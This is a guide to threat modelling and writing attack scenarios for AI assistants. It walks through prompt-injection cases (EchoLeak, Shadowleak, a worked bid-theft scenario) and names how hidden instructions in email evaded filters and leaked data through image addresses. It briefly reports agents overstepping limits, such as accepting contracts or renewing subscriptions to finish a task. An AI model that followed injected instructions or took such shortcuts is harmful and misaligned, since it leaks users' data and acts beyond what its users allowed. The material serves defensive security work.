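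Maps also go out of date. A tool that can only read files today may be able to change them after its next update. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of each tool's owner and expected effect, and reviewing any newly added action before anyone can use it. It also recommends considering tools together, because combining access to private data with the ability to send messages creates a route for leaks that neither creates alone. If the example assistant's makers start training a model on employees' mail, they need to add the training data and the computers that store it to the map, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* advises.

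Some teams have no map of their product, its assets or its trust boundaries. Leath and Huang (2026) complain in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that developers already have agents in production while the threat models lag behind.

### Applying STRIDE to each element

Once the map exists, the team can go through it with STRIDE, the list of six threat types. Not every threat applies to every element. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* gives each kind of element its own short list of threats, and the team considers how each one might apply.

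| Kind of element | Threats to check | Example from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People and outside systems | Spoofing, repudiation | A stranger emails the employee under the finance director's name |
| Processes | All six | A malicious attachment lets an outsider run code on the converter's server |
| Data stores | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service, and repudiation where logs are involved | A member of the support staff reads private mail in the logs |
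| Data flows | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone intercepts a prompt on its way to the model provider |

This works well for the attachment converter, the mailbox password and the logs. An engineer with no AI experience could find most of the problems in the table.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. When a stranger's email causes the assistant to send out a document, the stranger has in effect gained an employee's powers, which resembles elevation of privilege. But the email arrived by the normal route and the assistant was supposed to read it, so an engineer who checks each element for unauthorised access may find nothing wrong. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools.

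Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested three AI-specific threat modelling methods on a real product that reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The product's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. The researchers compared the threats they found with each method to a list of ten common risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Nine of the ten risks were relevant.

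The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection, although the product reads email from outsiders. The other two methods covered four, including prompt injection. None of the three covered supply-chain flaws, misinformation or excessive agency, which means giving an agent more freedom or power than it should have. The researchers examined only one product and had to judge which threats matched which risks. Still, the example assistant has a similar design, so its makers would be unwise to rely on any of these methods alone.

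A wrong but persuasive answer fits STRIDE even less well. Suppose an employee asks the example assistant how much notice a supplier's contract requires. It confidently answers "30 days" when the real figure is 90, so the company gives notice too late and has to pay for another year. Nobody impersonated anyone, changed any data or saw anything they shouldn't have. Microsoft wants teams to treat overreliance on wrong answers as seriously as technical failures, but STRIDE has no obvious category for it.

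Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that the team add such harms to the map by marking where a wrong answer could travel, who is responsible for checking it and where trusting it too much would be dangerous. On the example assistant's map, the contract answer goes straight from the model to the employee, and nobody else checks it. The team might decide that answers about contracts should always show the relevant clause.

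Agents can also do damage by mistake. Van hamme and colleagues imagine that the booking website's owner asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The assistant writes a database command that leaves out the condition "unpaid", so paid bookings disappear too and the payment system tries to refund them. STRIDE's "tampering" category doesn't fit this mistake, because it covers changes made without permission and the assistant had permission to change the database.

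STRIDE is still useful despite these gaps, and OpenAI still recommended it in August 2026, along with MITRE's catalogues. A team can cover much of what STRIDE misses by also asking, for each element, whether text from it could end up acting as an instruction and who would notice if the output were wrong.

### MAESTRO

Some practitioners prefer a method designed for agents from the start. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is a reasonable starting point but struggles with unpredictable agents, poisoned training data and agents that interact with each other. His alternative, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, is called MAESTRO. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

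1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, such as databases and document retrieval
3. Agent frameworks, the software kits used to build agents
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability, including logs and monitoring
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and other agents

The team sorts its product's components into these layers and goes through a list of threats for each layer. It then looks for attacks that cross layers, assesses the risks, plans defences and keeps monitoring. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, the attacker uses a flaw in the infrastructure to reach a running agent and put malicious data into its data store. That data then corrupts the next version of the model.

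MAESTRO is most helpful for the example assistant at the layers an AI team might overlook. Huang's list for layer 5 includes leaks through logs and monitoring dashboards, which would lead the team to the private emails in its own logs. Other entries, such as fake reviews in agent marketplaces, don't apply to an office assistant. A company that rents its model also can't do much about how the provider trained it.

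Layers also show less clearly than a data flow diagram who can influence what. MAESTRO puts the assistant's memory and the shared documents in the same data operations layer, although the assistant writes the memory and staff write the documents. It makes sense to draw the data flows first, then use MAESTRO to look for omissions. Huang argues for the framework but doesn't test it against STRIDE on a real product, so the longer lists may not find more of the threats that matter.

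The framework is also changing, and Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers. They follow the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), a separate design for agent systems that groups three layers under infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, four under agency, environment and execution, and three under governance and accountability. A team that uses MAESTRO should record which version it used, or its next review will be hard to compare with the last.

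### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much quicker check, and a team with a good map can do it in a few minutes. It concerns three properties of an agent:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to steal data has to get instructions in, reach something valuable and get it out again, so blocking any one of these steps stops the attack.

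The example assistant has all three. Meta discusses a very similar email bot and describes a way to remove each property:

| Property removed | What changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | The bot reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | The bot has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | Most of the reason for having it |
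| C | The bot sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Some speed |

For an office assistant, the third option is probably the least disruptive, and the approval screen was supposed to provide it. The quick replies undo that protection. So do images in the chat window, because an image address can carry data out even if the assistant sends no email. A team that checked only the design document against the rule would approve a product that breaks it.

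Meta applies the rule to each session, which begins with a fresh context window (the text the model can see), but the example assistant's memory survives from one session to the next. A stranger's instructions could enter memory on Monday, in a session without access to private documents, and take effect on Tuesday, in a session with access. The team should therefore treat memory as an untrustworthy input unless it knows where every note came from.

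Meta says the rule addresses the worst results of prompt injection, not everything that can go wrong. Users may approve a warning without reading it, and agents make mistakes. The booking assistant could satisfy the rule by taking instructions only from its owner and still cancel all the paid bookings.

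## Writing realistic attack scenarios

The example assistant's map shows that a stranger's email can end up in the same prompt as a confidential document. To turn this into an attack scenario, the team has to decide who the stranger is, what they want and what they would do.

### Describing the actor

A useful profile covers six things:

- Goal: what the actor wants, in terms they would use themselves. A thief wants a customer list and doesn't care whether prompt injection is the way to get it.
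- Access: what they can reach at the start, such as an employee's inbox or a paid account.
- Skill: what they can do without help, and what they can do with it.
- Budget: how much money and time the goal is worth to them.
- Attempts: how often they can try before someone notices or blocks them.
- Knowledge: what they know about the product, and what they could find out.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, recommend a similar profile of goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They want it to cover the whole system, because fooling a model is rarely a real attacker's final aim. The system also limits what an attacker can learn. Facebook's spam detection, for example, combined several layers of checks and did not return results instantly, so a spammer would have struggled to work out what had caught a message.

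Budget and attempts need separate entries because an attack can require little of one and a lot of the other. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time.

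### Evidence about attackers

A company with a product already in use can start with its own logs, which may show who probes the product, how often they try and when they give up. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used such records to study 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

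About 69 per cent of the accounts used Claude, Anthropic's model, to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but those accounts had the highest average risk scores, which measured how worrying each case of misuse was. An actor's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (r = 0.28), so a profile that describes an attacker as "highly skilled" and little else may not be much use.

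A company with a new product has no logs of its own, so it has to rely on evidence from other companies. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all publish reports on attackers they have caught. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations of break-ins, on Gemini and on the group's own research. These reports are good sources for attackers' goals and habits, but not for how common an attack is. Anthropic, for example, chose the most notable and novel cases for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

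Most of the cases also involve people using AI to attack something else, but the example assistant's makers need to know who attacks AI products. Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen private companies frequently try to copy models by extracting their behaviour, but had seen no direct attacks on generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled and often state-backed.

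Ordinary criminals are probably a more pressing concern for an office assistant. Anthropic lists prompt injection against OpenClaw assistants among the methods of opportunistic attackers. In one series of break-ins, criminals stole companies' keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The example assistant's makers hold a similar key to their model provider's service, so a thief may be after that key rather than anyone's email.

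MITRE's ATLAS case studies are another source, but the team should check who carried out each attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics performed some of the attacks without malice, sometimes against real products. Such a case proves an attack is possible, but it may not be clear who would want to carry it out.

### Simple methods and AI help

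Much of the academic work on attacking AI relies on gradients. The attacker calculates how small changes to an input would affect the model's output, then combines the changes that push the model towards a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that anyone had done this in a real attack.

They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which couldn't confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone, so experts had to sort them by hand. In a sample of pages that evaded the detector, the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. The researchers admitted that they couldn't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, and an attack that nobody detects won't appear in a database.

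This evidence is from before companies put language models into most of their products, but later experience supports it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found in 2025 that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods and sometimes better. Gradient methods usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. In one test, a model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers put the instructions on an image.

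By late 2026 AI had changed the speed of attacks more than their methods. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes Google's November finding that intruders still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software, but now work faster and on a larger scale. One operator used a group of AI agents to compare popular web applications before and after a security patch, find the flaw that the patch fixed, write an exploit and launch it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process with no human involved. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another campaign, in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud service and then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

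Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. In one of its cases, a hacktivist with stolen keys kept up a campaign against several victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of their study to 56 per cent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

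A scenario writer should be careful with the label "low-skilled", because someone who can't program may still use AI to send hundreds of well-written emails, each slightly different, and respond sensibly when one fails. One espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. But Google found that the attack tools now in circulation sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. A realistic low-skilled attacker in 2026 is therefore persistent and fast, but also fairly noisy.

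### Microsoft's ontology

Once the team has chosen an actor, it needs a standard way to record the rest of the scenario. Microsoft's AI red team uses a fixed set of fields, which it calls an ontology, to describe an attack or an accidental failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the ontology with an assistant that summarises email.

| Field | What goes in it | Email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test, from end to end | An assistant that summarises a user's email |
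| Actor | The person the red team imitates | A scammer |
| Tactics | The broad stages of the attack | Getting instructions to the assistant |
| Techniques | The method used at each stage | Indirect prompt injection |
| Procedure | The steps someone would need to repeat the attack | Send an email with hidden instructions to show a malicious link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data |
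| Impact | What happens as a result | The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware |

The red team matches tactics and techniques to entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can, which makes it easier to compare findings from different products.

Impact is the last field, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend filling it in first. The team asks what real-world damage could happen, given what the product can do and where people use it, and then works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. A team that starts from a favourite technique is more likely to find something that doesn't matter. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and a technique that works on both is much more dangerous where patient records are involved.

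Knowing what the product can do also rules out some attacks. Attackers sometimes disguise instructions in an encoding that a large model can read. A small model may not understand the encoding, so testing it this way would probably waste time.

The example assistant's makers have already done part of this work, because each of their "never do" limits describes an impact. One limit is that company documents never leave without approval. A document can leave only through some channel, such as an email or the address of a web image. Before that, the model has to request the document, and before that, the prompt has to contain instructions to do so. An outsider could supply those instructions in an email, and a contractor could put them in a shared file. These two actors have different access, so each needs a separate scenario.

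### From "fraud" to an automated scam

An automated scammer that Microsoft's red team built from a jailbroken model and speech software shows how a harm category becomes a scenario. The category "fraud" specifies only an impact. The red team added an actor, a scammer with ordinary access to an advanced language model, and a procedure, which began with a jailbreak assuring the model that nobody would be harmed. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training and the impact as a victim losing money or having their identity stolen.

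The resulting scenario tests whether one person could run convincing phone calls without hiring callers, which matters much more to a criminal's profits than help writing an email.

Microsoft's published account omits several parts of the profile, including the scammer's budget, the number of calls and the kind of victim. The demonstration also didn't measure how many people would fall for the scam. A fuller profile might describe a gang with $1,000 and a leaked list of 5,000 pensioners, and define a successful call as one in which the person reads out a security code from their bank. The team could then compare the cost of the scam with the cost of hiring human callers.

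Anthropic (2025) included a romance scam bot in its case studies of misuse, and its 2026 report describes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. A team writing a scam scenario could use these cases to choose a realistic victim and method.

### NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain

The procedure field can hold any list of steps, so a writer can easily leave one out. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* adapts the older kill chain to attacks on AI applications. The adapted version has five stages and a loop that attackers can use to extend their control.

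NVIDIA's worked example is an application that answers questions using a database of documents. It retrieves passages related to the user's question and gives both to a language model. The attacker wants documents in the database that only authorised users may see.

1. Recon: the attacker studies how the product works and which data they could put into it. In the example, they read the public documentation, provoke error messages and discover that the application also collects comments from a developer forum. They also find that it doesn't remove certain invisible characters.
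2. Poison: the attacker puts malicious content where the model will eventually read it. Here they write a forum post with hidden instructions, and the application copies the post into its database.
3. Hijack: the model reads the content and starts to serve the attacker. Another user asks about the topic of the post, so the application retrieves the post together with internal documents. The model follows the hidden instructions and encodes the documents for sending.
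4. Persist: the attacker's influence lasts beyond one reply. In the example this takes no extra work, because the post stays in the database and any related question can set it off again.
5. Iterate or pivot: the attacker uses the hijacked product to poison more data, change an agent's goals or give it new orders. This application follows a fixed sequence and can't choose its own next step, so the example skips the loop.
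6. Impact: the model's output has an effect outside the model. The user's browser loads the reply, which makes it contact the attacker's server and hand over the data.

The defender can interrupt the attack at several points. The application could remove invisible characters before storing a post, process forum comments separately from internal documents, or delete web addresses from replies. NVIDIA stresses the last stage because a model usually can't do damage until other software acts on its output.

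The two frameworks have different gaps. Microsoft's form has no field for whether an attack persists or can spread, which NVIDIA's kill chain stages prompt a writer to consider. The kill chain leaves out the attacker's motive. It also covers only attacks on AI applications, so it doesn't fit the automated scammer or a distressed user who receives a harmful reply. Nor does it fit the flaw in Microsoft's video-processing application, where nobody hijacked a model.

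A team can use Microsoft's fields for the whole scenario and add NVIDIA's stages to check the procedure when the attack involves a hijacked model.

### EchoLeak

A real case is a good way to check whether a form has the right fields. EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, discovered it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they told Microsoft in January 2025, which finished the fix in May. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way, so EchoLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have done.

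The actor was an outsider who could send email to an employee but couldn't use Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the researchers' own account, which fits NVIDIA's stages quite well:

1. Recon: the researchers studied which outside addresses Copilot's web page was allowed to contact. They found a Microsoft service on the approved list that would pass a request on to another server.
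2. Poison: they sent an email with instructions that appeared to be for its human reader. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let it through. The email covered many everyday office topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.
3. Hijack: when the employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot read the email alongside internal information. The model followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive details and put them into the address of an image.
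4. Impact: the employee's browser tried to load the image and sent the details, through the approved service, to the researchers' server.

Ravia doesn't discuss persistence, but the email would presumably have stayed in the mailbox and might have worked again. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee had little chance of noticing the attack.

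The attack got past four safeguards: the injection filter, the removal of outside links, the browser's list of approved addresses and Copilot's source citations. An early version needed the employee to click a link. The researchers replaced the link with an image that loads by itself, but the browser blocked it. Their next route worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to a website, so they kept looking until they found one that required no action at all. A scenario that allowed only one attempt would have ended at the first obstacle and made Copilot look safer than it was.

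Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click", but the employee still has to use the assistant. The threat model in *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, therefore includes a victim who occasionally asks Copilot something. This kind of detail belongs in a scenario because an attack on a feature that nobody uses will rarely succeed.

Microsoft could have written much of this scenario in advance. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks all combined private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out, which are roughly the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Testing by harm category would probably have missed this one, because Copilot's reply didn't need to contain anything hateful, violent or illegal.

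A later attack shows why the exit route matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a Gmail inbox. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring might have recorded nothing. A scenario for this product would be unrealistic if it relied on the company's security staff to spot the leak.

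### Users who mean no harm

The same profile works for ordinary users, such as the distressed users in Microsoft's chatbot tests, although some entries differ. An employee using the example assistant has a legitimate goal, wide access and little knowledge of how the assistant works.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to "send Sam the salary figures". The employee has a colleague called Sam, but a supplier also called Sam wrote that morning. The assistant replies to the supplier with the figures. The impact is much the same as in a data theft, but there is no hostile text for a filter to catch.

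The number of attempts matters even more for accidental failures than for attacks. If 2,000 employees each make ten requests a day, and the assistant picks the wrong recipient once in every 10,000 requests, it will misdirect about two emails a day. An attacker with twenty tries would probably never see this failure.

It helps to give these users realistic habits, such as pasting in text from websites, approving warnings without reading them, writing vague requests and trusting answers that sound confident. A scenario in which the employee carefully checks every draft tests the product in a way that few people will use it.

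### The agent as an actor

Sometimes an agent takes harmful steps even though no attacker has hijacked it and the user has asked for nothing wrong. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues compared such systems to insider threats, but thought the systems posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial settings. That assessment now looks too reassuring, because in July 2026 a model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

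The comparison with an insider is useful mainly for the access entry, because an agent doesn't need to break in either. The team can start from the permissions the agent already has and ask what the worst use of them would be. The example assistant can read any document the employee can open and write to anyone in the employee's name. It may also have better knowledge of the company than any outsider, and it can make an attempt during each task.

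The goal is harder to fill in, because an agent has no debts, grudges or new job with a competitor, which are what investigators look for in human insiders. It is more sensible to start with the task and ask which harmful shortcuts would help complete it. The invoice agent that tried to renew its own subscription is a good model because the writer doesn't need to assume a hidden motive. In a version for the example assistant, an employee asks it to get a supplier's agreement by five o'clock. The supplier wants a higher price, and the assistant accepts in the employee's name, breaking the rule against agreeing to contracts.

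Some of the usual measures against insiders, such as interviewing an employee's former managers or relying on most employees' fear of losing their job, don't transfer well to an AI assistant either. Copies of one model tend to share the same faults, so if the assistant takes this shortcut for one employee, it may well take it for hundreds. The scenario should state how many copies are running and who would notice the first mistake.

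### A scenario for the example assistant

The makers of the example assistant base their scenario on a customer, a construction company bidding for a contract. They start with the impact, which is that a rival learns the company's price before the deadline. They then work backwards to the attacker and settle on an outsider who can only send email.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant as employees use it, including the mailbox connection, document search, memory and quick replies |
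| Actor | A freelance information broker whom the rival has hired |
| Goal | The total price in the company's draft bid |
| Access | Can email any employee, but has no account at the company |
| Skill | Can't write malware; uses a chatbot to write and vary emails |
| Budget | $2,000 and ten days |
| Attempts | Unlimited practice on a rented copy of the assistant, then about 20 emails before someone at the company becomes suspicious |
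| Knowledge | Knows from a press release that the company uses the assistant, but doesn't know what the bid document is called |
| Weakness | A stranger's text shares a prompt with the developers' instructions, and quick replies skip the approval screen |
| Impact | The rival undercuts the bid and the company loses the contract |

They then write the procedure, using NVIDIA's stages as a guide:

1. Recon: the broker rents the assistant, sends test emails to it and discovers that quick replies in an existing thread go out without approval.
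2. Poison: the broker asks one of the company's estimators an innocent question about building materials. The estimator answers, which creates a thread. The broker's next email contains hidden instructions to find the current bid and include its total in a reply.
3. Hijack: the estimator asks the assistant, "What does this supplier want?" The assistant reads the email, follows the instructions and searches the shared documents for the bid.
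4. Persist: the assistant saves a note that this supplier should receive updated prices.
5. Impact: a quick reply carries the price to the broker. If the company changes its bid and the estimator uses the assistant in the same thread again, the note may cause it to send the new price too.

The attack succeeds if the correct price reaches the broker before the deadline without the estimator approving the message. If the assistant finds the price but doesn't send it, the testers record how far the attack got. If the approval screen appears, they also need to decide what a busy estimator would do with it.

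If quick replies don't work, the makers have the broker try one alternative, getting the price out through the address of an image in the chat window. A broker with ten days and 20 emails would keep trying after one route was blocked, as the researchers behind EchoLeak did.

### Common faults

A weak version of this scenario might read, "A hacker uses prompt injection to compromise the assistant." It doesn't state the attacker's goal, so nobody can tell when the attack has succeeded. Two testers could report opposite results for the same product, because one might count the attack as a success when the assistant repeats a silly word and the other only when it deletes a mailbox.

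Another mistake is to give the attacker unlimited access. A broker with enough control over the developers' servers to edit their instructions to the assistant could probably read the customer's documents directly and would have no reason to trick the assistant. Allowing unlimited attempts causes a similar problem, because almost any product will fail eventually, and the result won't show whether a real attacker would get that far. If the team wants to test an attacker with high-level access, it should explain how they got it, for example by bribing an administrator.

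Writers also overlook easier attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a real attacker to choose the easiest way to reach the goal. If the broker could open the bid by guessing a contractor's password, the team should write that scenario first and not spend its time on an elaborate plan to corrupt the model's training data.

This rule needs care, because the easiest route may not involve the product. The broker might phone the estimator and pretend to be a colleague. The construction company should worry about that call, but the assistant's makers can do little about it. The makers still need the email scenario, because a method that works on one customer may work on all the others with almost no extra effort from the broker.

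A scenario can also be too exact. If it includes the full text of the malicious email, testers may check only whether the assistant resists that one message. It is better to specify the actor, the limits and the result, and let testers vary the wording and the order of the steps as a real attacker would.

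## Ranking scenarios for testing

To test the bid scenario properly, the example assistant's makers need a dummy customer, a mailbox full of believable email threads and someone to play the broker for ten days. They could easily write fifty such scenarios but have time to test perhaps ten before the next release.

### Impact times likelihood

Teams usually multiply each scenario's impact by its likelihood and test the highest scores first. If the team measures impact in money and likelihood in occurrences per year, the score is the expected loss per year. A failure that costs $10,000 and happens twice a year then ranks the same as one that costs $20,000 and happens once a year.

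Teams without such figures often rate impact and likelihood from one to five. This is quicker but can distort the ranking. A constant nuisance (impact one, likelihood five) scores the same as a rare disaster (impact five, likelihood one), although the disaster might cost a million times more.

Microsoft argued in February 2026 that multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't work for products used on a massive scale. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day worldwide. A tiny likelihood also makes a severe risk look small, so teams feel pressure to dismiss it. Microsoft recommends setting priorities by impact alone, so that severe risks get attention however rare they are. Teams can then use likelihood to choose the response. People can review and escalate rare, severe failures, but frequent failures need automated controls.

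Suppose the example assistant writes five million email summaries a day across all its customers, and one in a million leaves out an important deadline. That is about five omitted deadlines a day, or 1,825 a year. A tester who checked 10,000 summaries would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing one.

### Four scenarios under both rules

The makers estimate the losses from four scenarios, including their customers' losses. The figures are invented.

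| Scenario | Loss each time | Times a year | Expected loss a year | Rank by product | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder breaks in through the attachment converter and copies every customer's mail | $200 million | 0.0025 (once in 400 years) | $500,000 | 3 | 1 |
| A broker gets a customer's bid price | $1 million | 3 | $3 million | 2 | 2 |
| A summary leaves out a deadline | $3,000 | 1,825 | About $5.5 million | 1 | 3 |
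| A stranger's email adds an advert to a summary | $1 | 50,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 4 |

The break-in and the missed deadline swap places. The missed deadline comes first under the product rule because the makers counted how often it happens in a year. If they had rated its likelihood per summary, "one in a million" would have received the lowest rating, and they might never have tested it. Microsoft's example is therefore a good argument for counting failures across the whole product, but it doesn't show that multiplying is wrong.

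The break-in is a better argument for Microsoft's rule. "Once in 400 years" is little more than a guess. If the true figure is once in 40 years, the expected loss is $5 million and the break-in rises to second place. An average also doesn't show that a $200 million loss could bankrupt the makers, while they could probably survive years of missed deadlines.

If the makers ignored likelihood, they would put off testing the failure that costs their customers the most in a normal year. They would also struggle to choose between severe scenarios, since a writer can make almost any scenario end in disaster by adding enough steps. A break-in that requires bribing three engineers would rank the same as one that requires only an unpatched converter.

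Severity alone is a poor guide for ranking, as an example from ordinary software shows. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites Cisco's security researchers, who found that Microsoft's October updates covered 1,415 flaws, 85 of them critical, and that attackers were known to have exploited one. A company that fixed the critical flaws first would have spent nearly all its time on flaws that nobody was known to be exploiting, though attackers may exploit some of them later.

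A sensible compromise is to reserve some testing time for any scenario whose impact the company could not accept, and to rank the rest by expected loss. The reserved test can be small. For the break-in, an engineer could check in an afternoon whether the converter is up to date and whether it can reach the stored mail, which is much less work than staging the whole attack.

Microsoft also wants a response plan for every threat the team identifies, including unlikely ones. Nobody can check five million summaries a day by hand, so the makers might have a program pick out the dates in each email and show them beside the summary. For the break-in, they could make sure someone on call has the authority to shut down the converter.

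### Other reasons to move a scenario up or down

When the team has no figures for likelihood, it can make a rough estimate from the actor profile. The broker has a budget of $2,000, so the attack makes sense if the rival will pay $20,000 to learn the price, but not if it will pay only $500. The team should compare costs and income for a whole campaign against many customers, because one success might cover the cost of all the failed attempts.

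The model also has to be able to carry out the attack. In the bid scenario, it must find the right document, pick out the total and put it in a reply. A tester can check this with little effort by asking for the same steps openly in the chat window. If the model still can't manage them, the scenario can wait until the makers switch to a better model, when they should repeat the check.

If an attacker could reach the same goal more easily, for example by guessing a contractor's password, the team has a reason to rank the email scenario lower for now, because blocking the email attack alone would barely reduce the customer's risk.

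### How often attackers use known flaws

It also matters whether anyone carries out such attacks. The best figures are for ordinary software. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, a share that has remained steady.

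*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) calculates the 1.4 per cent figure by dividing the 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 by the number of flaws published in the same six months. Some of the 495 had been public for years, so the figure is not the chance that attackers will eventually use a new flaw. The ratio was 2.7 per cent in late 2023 and has fallen because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number of exploited ones.

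Another way to count is to track how many of the flaws published in a given year are exploited. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025. The number exploited can still rise. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, does not divide the first count by the second, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the number published without a change in attackers' behaviour.

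A low share can also hide a growing problem. If the number of flaws doubles and 1.4 per cent of them are still exploited, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found exploitations had grown by almost 100 per cent. Cisco's researchers found a 37 per cent rise on a list kept by the US government.

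The example assistant's makers can use this evidence for the attachment converter because it is ordinary software. They should check whether attackers are already exploiting any flaw in it and whether outsiders can reach it. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) similarly recommends adding exploitation data, exposure and business impact to severity scores.

The 1.4 per cent is a poor guide to prompt injection, for several reasons:

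- The registers list separate flaws in particular programs, most of which a patch can remove. Prompt injection is a general weakness that an attacker can exploit with endless different wordings, so it is unclear what would count as one flaw.
- A company that runs an AI product on its own servers can often fix a problem without registering it, so both the flaw and any attacks may be missing from the count.
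- A hijacked assistant uses permissions it already has. OWASP warns that its actions may look legitimate to security monitoring, so nobody may notice the attack.
- Attackers may need less work to turn a demonstration into an attack. OWASP considers the gap negligible for agents because the malicious instructions are often in plain language.

The last point is OWASP's judgement, and OWASP gives no attack counts to support it. Garrity found 28 flaws in AI systems among the 495, but the examples he describes are mostly familiar break-ins. In one, attackers got into LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, and stole login details. He doesn't say how many flaws in AI systems went unexploited, so there is no comparable rate for AI. The makers should treat the rate for prompt injection as unknown and avoid ranking a scenario lower just because few attacks are on record.

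### A risk assessment of Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapts a risk method from the car industry, the standard ISO/SAE 21434, to Google's Gemini assistants. In a typical attack, someone sends the victim a calendar invitation with malicious instructions in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, Gemini reads the title and follows the instructions. The researchers assessed 14 threats and demonstrated most of them on their own accounts.

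In one study, researchers rated each threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four ratings as its impact score. For example, an attack that opens the windows of someone's home was rated severe for safety, because a burglar could get in, and critical for privacy, so its impact score was critical.

For likelihood, they scored six factors from 0 to 3 and took the average. A higher score means an easier attack.

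| Factor | What earns a 3 | Typical attack | Estimate with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | Little knowledge of computers | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| Action by the victim | None | 2 | 2 |
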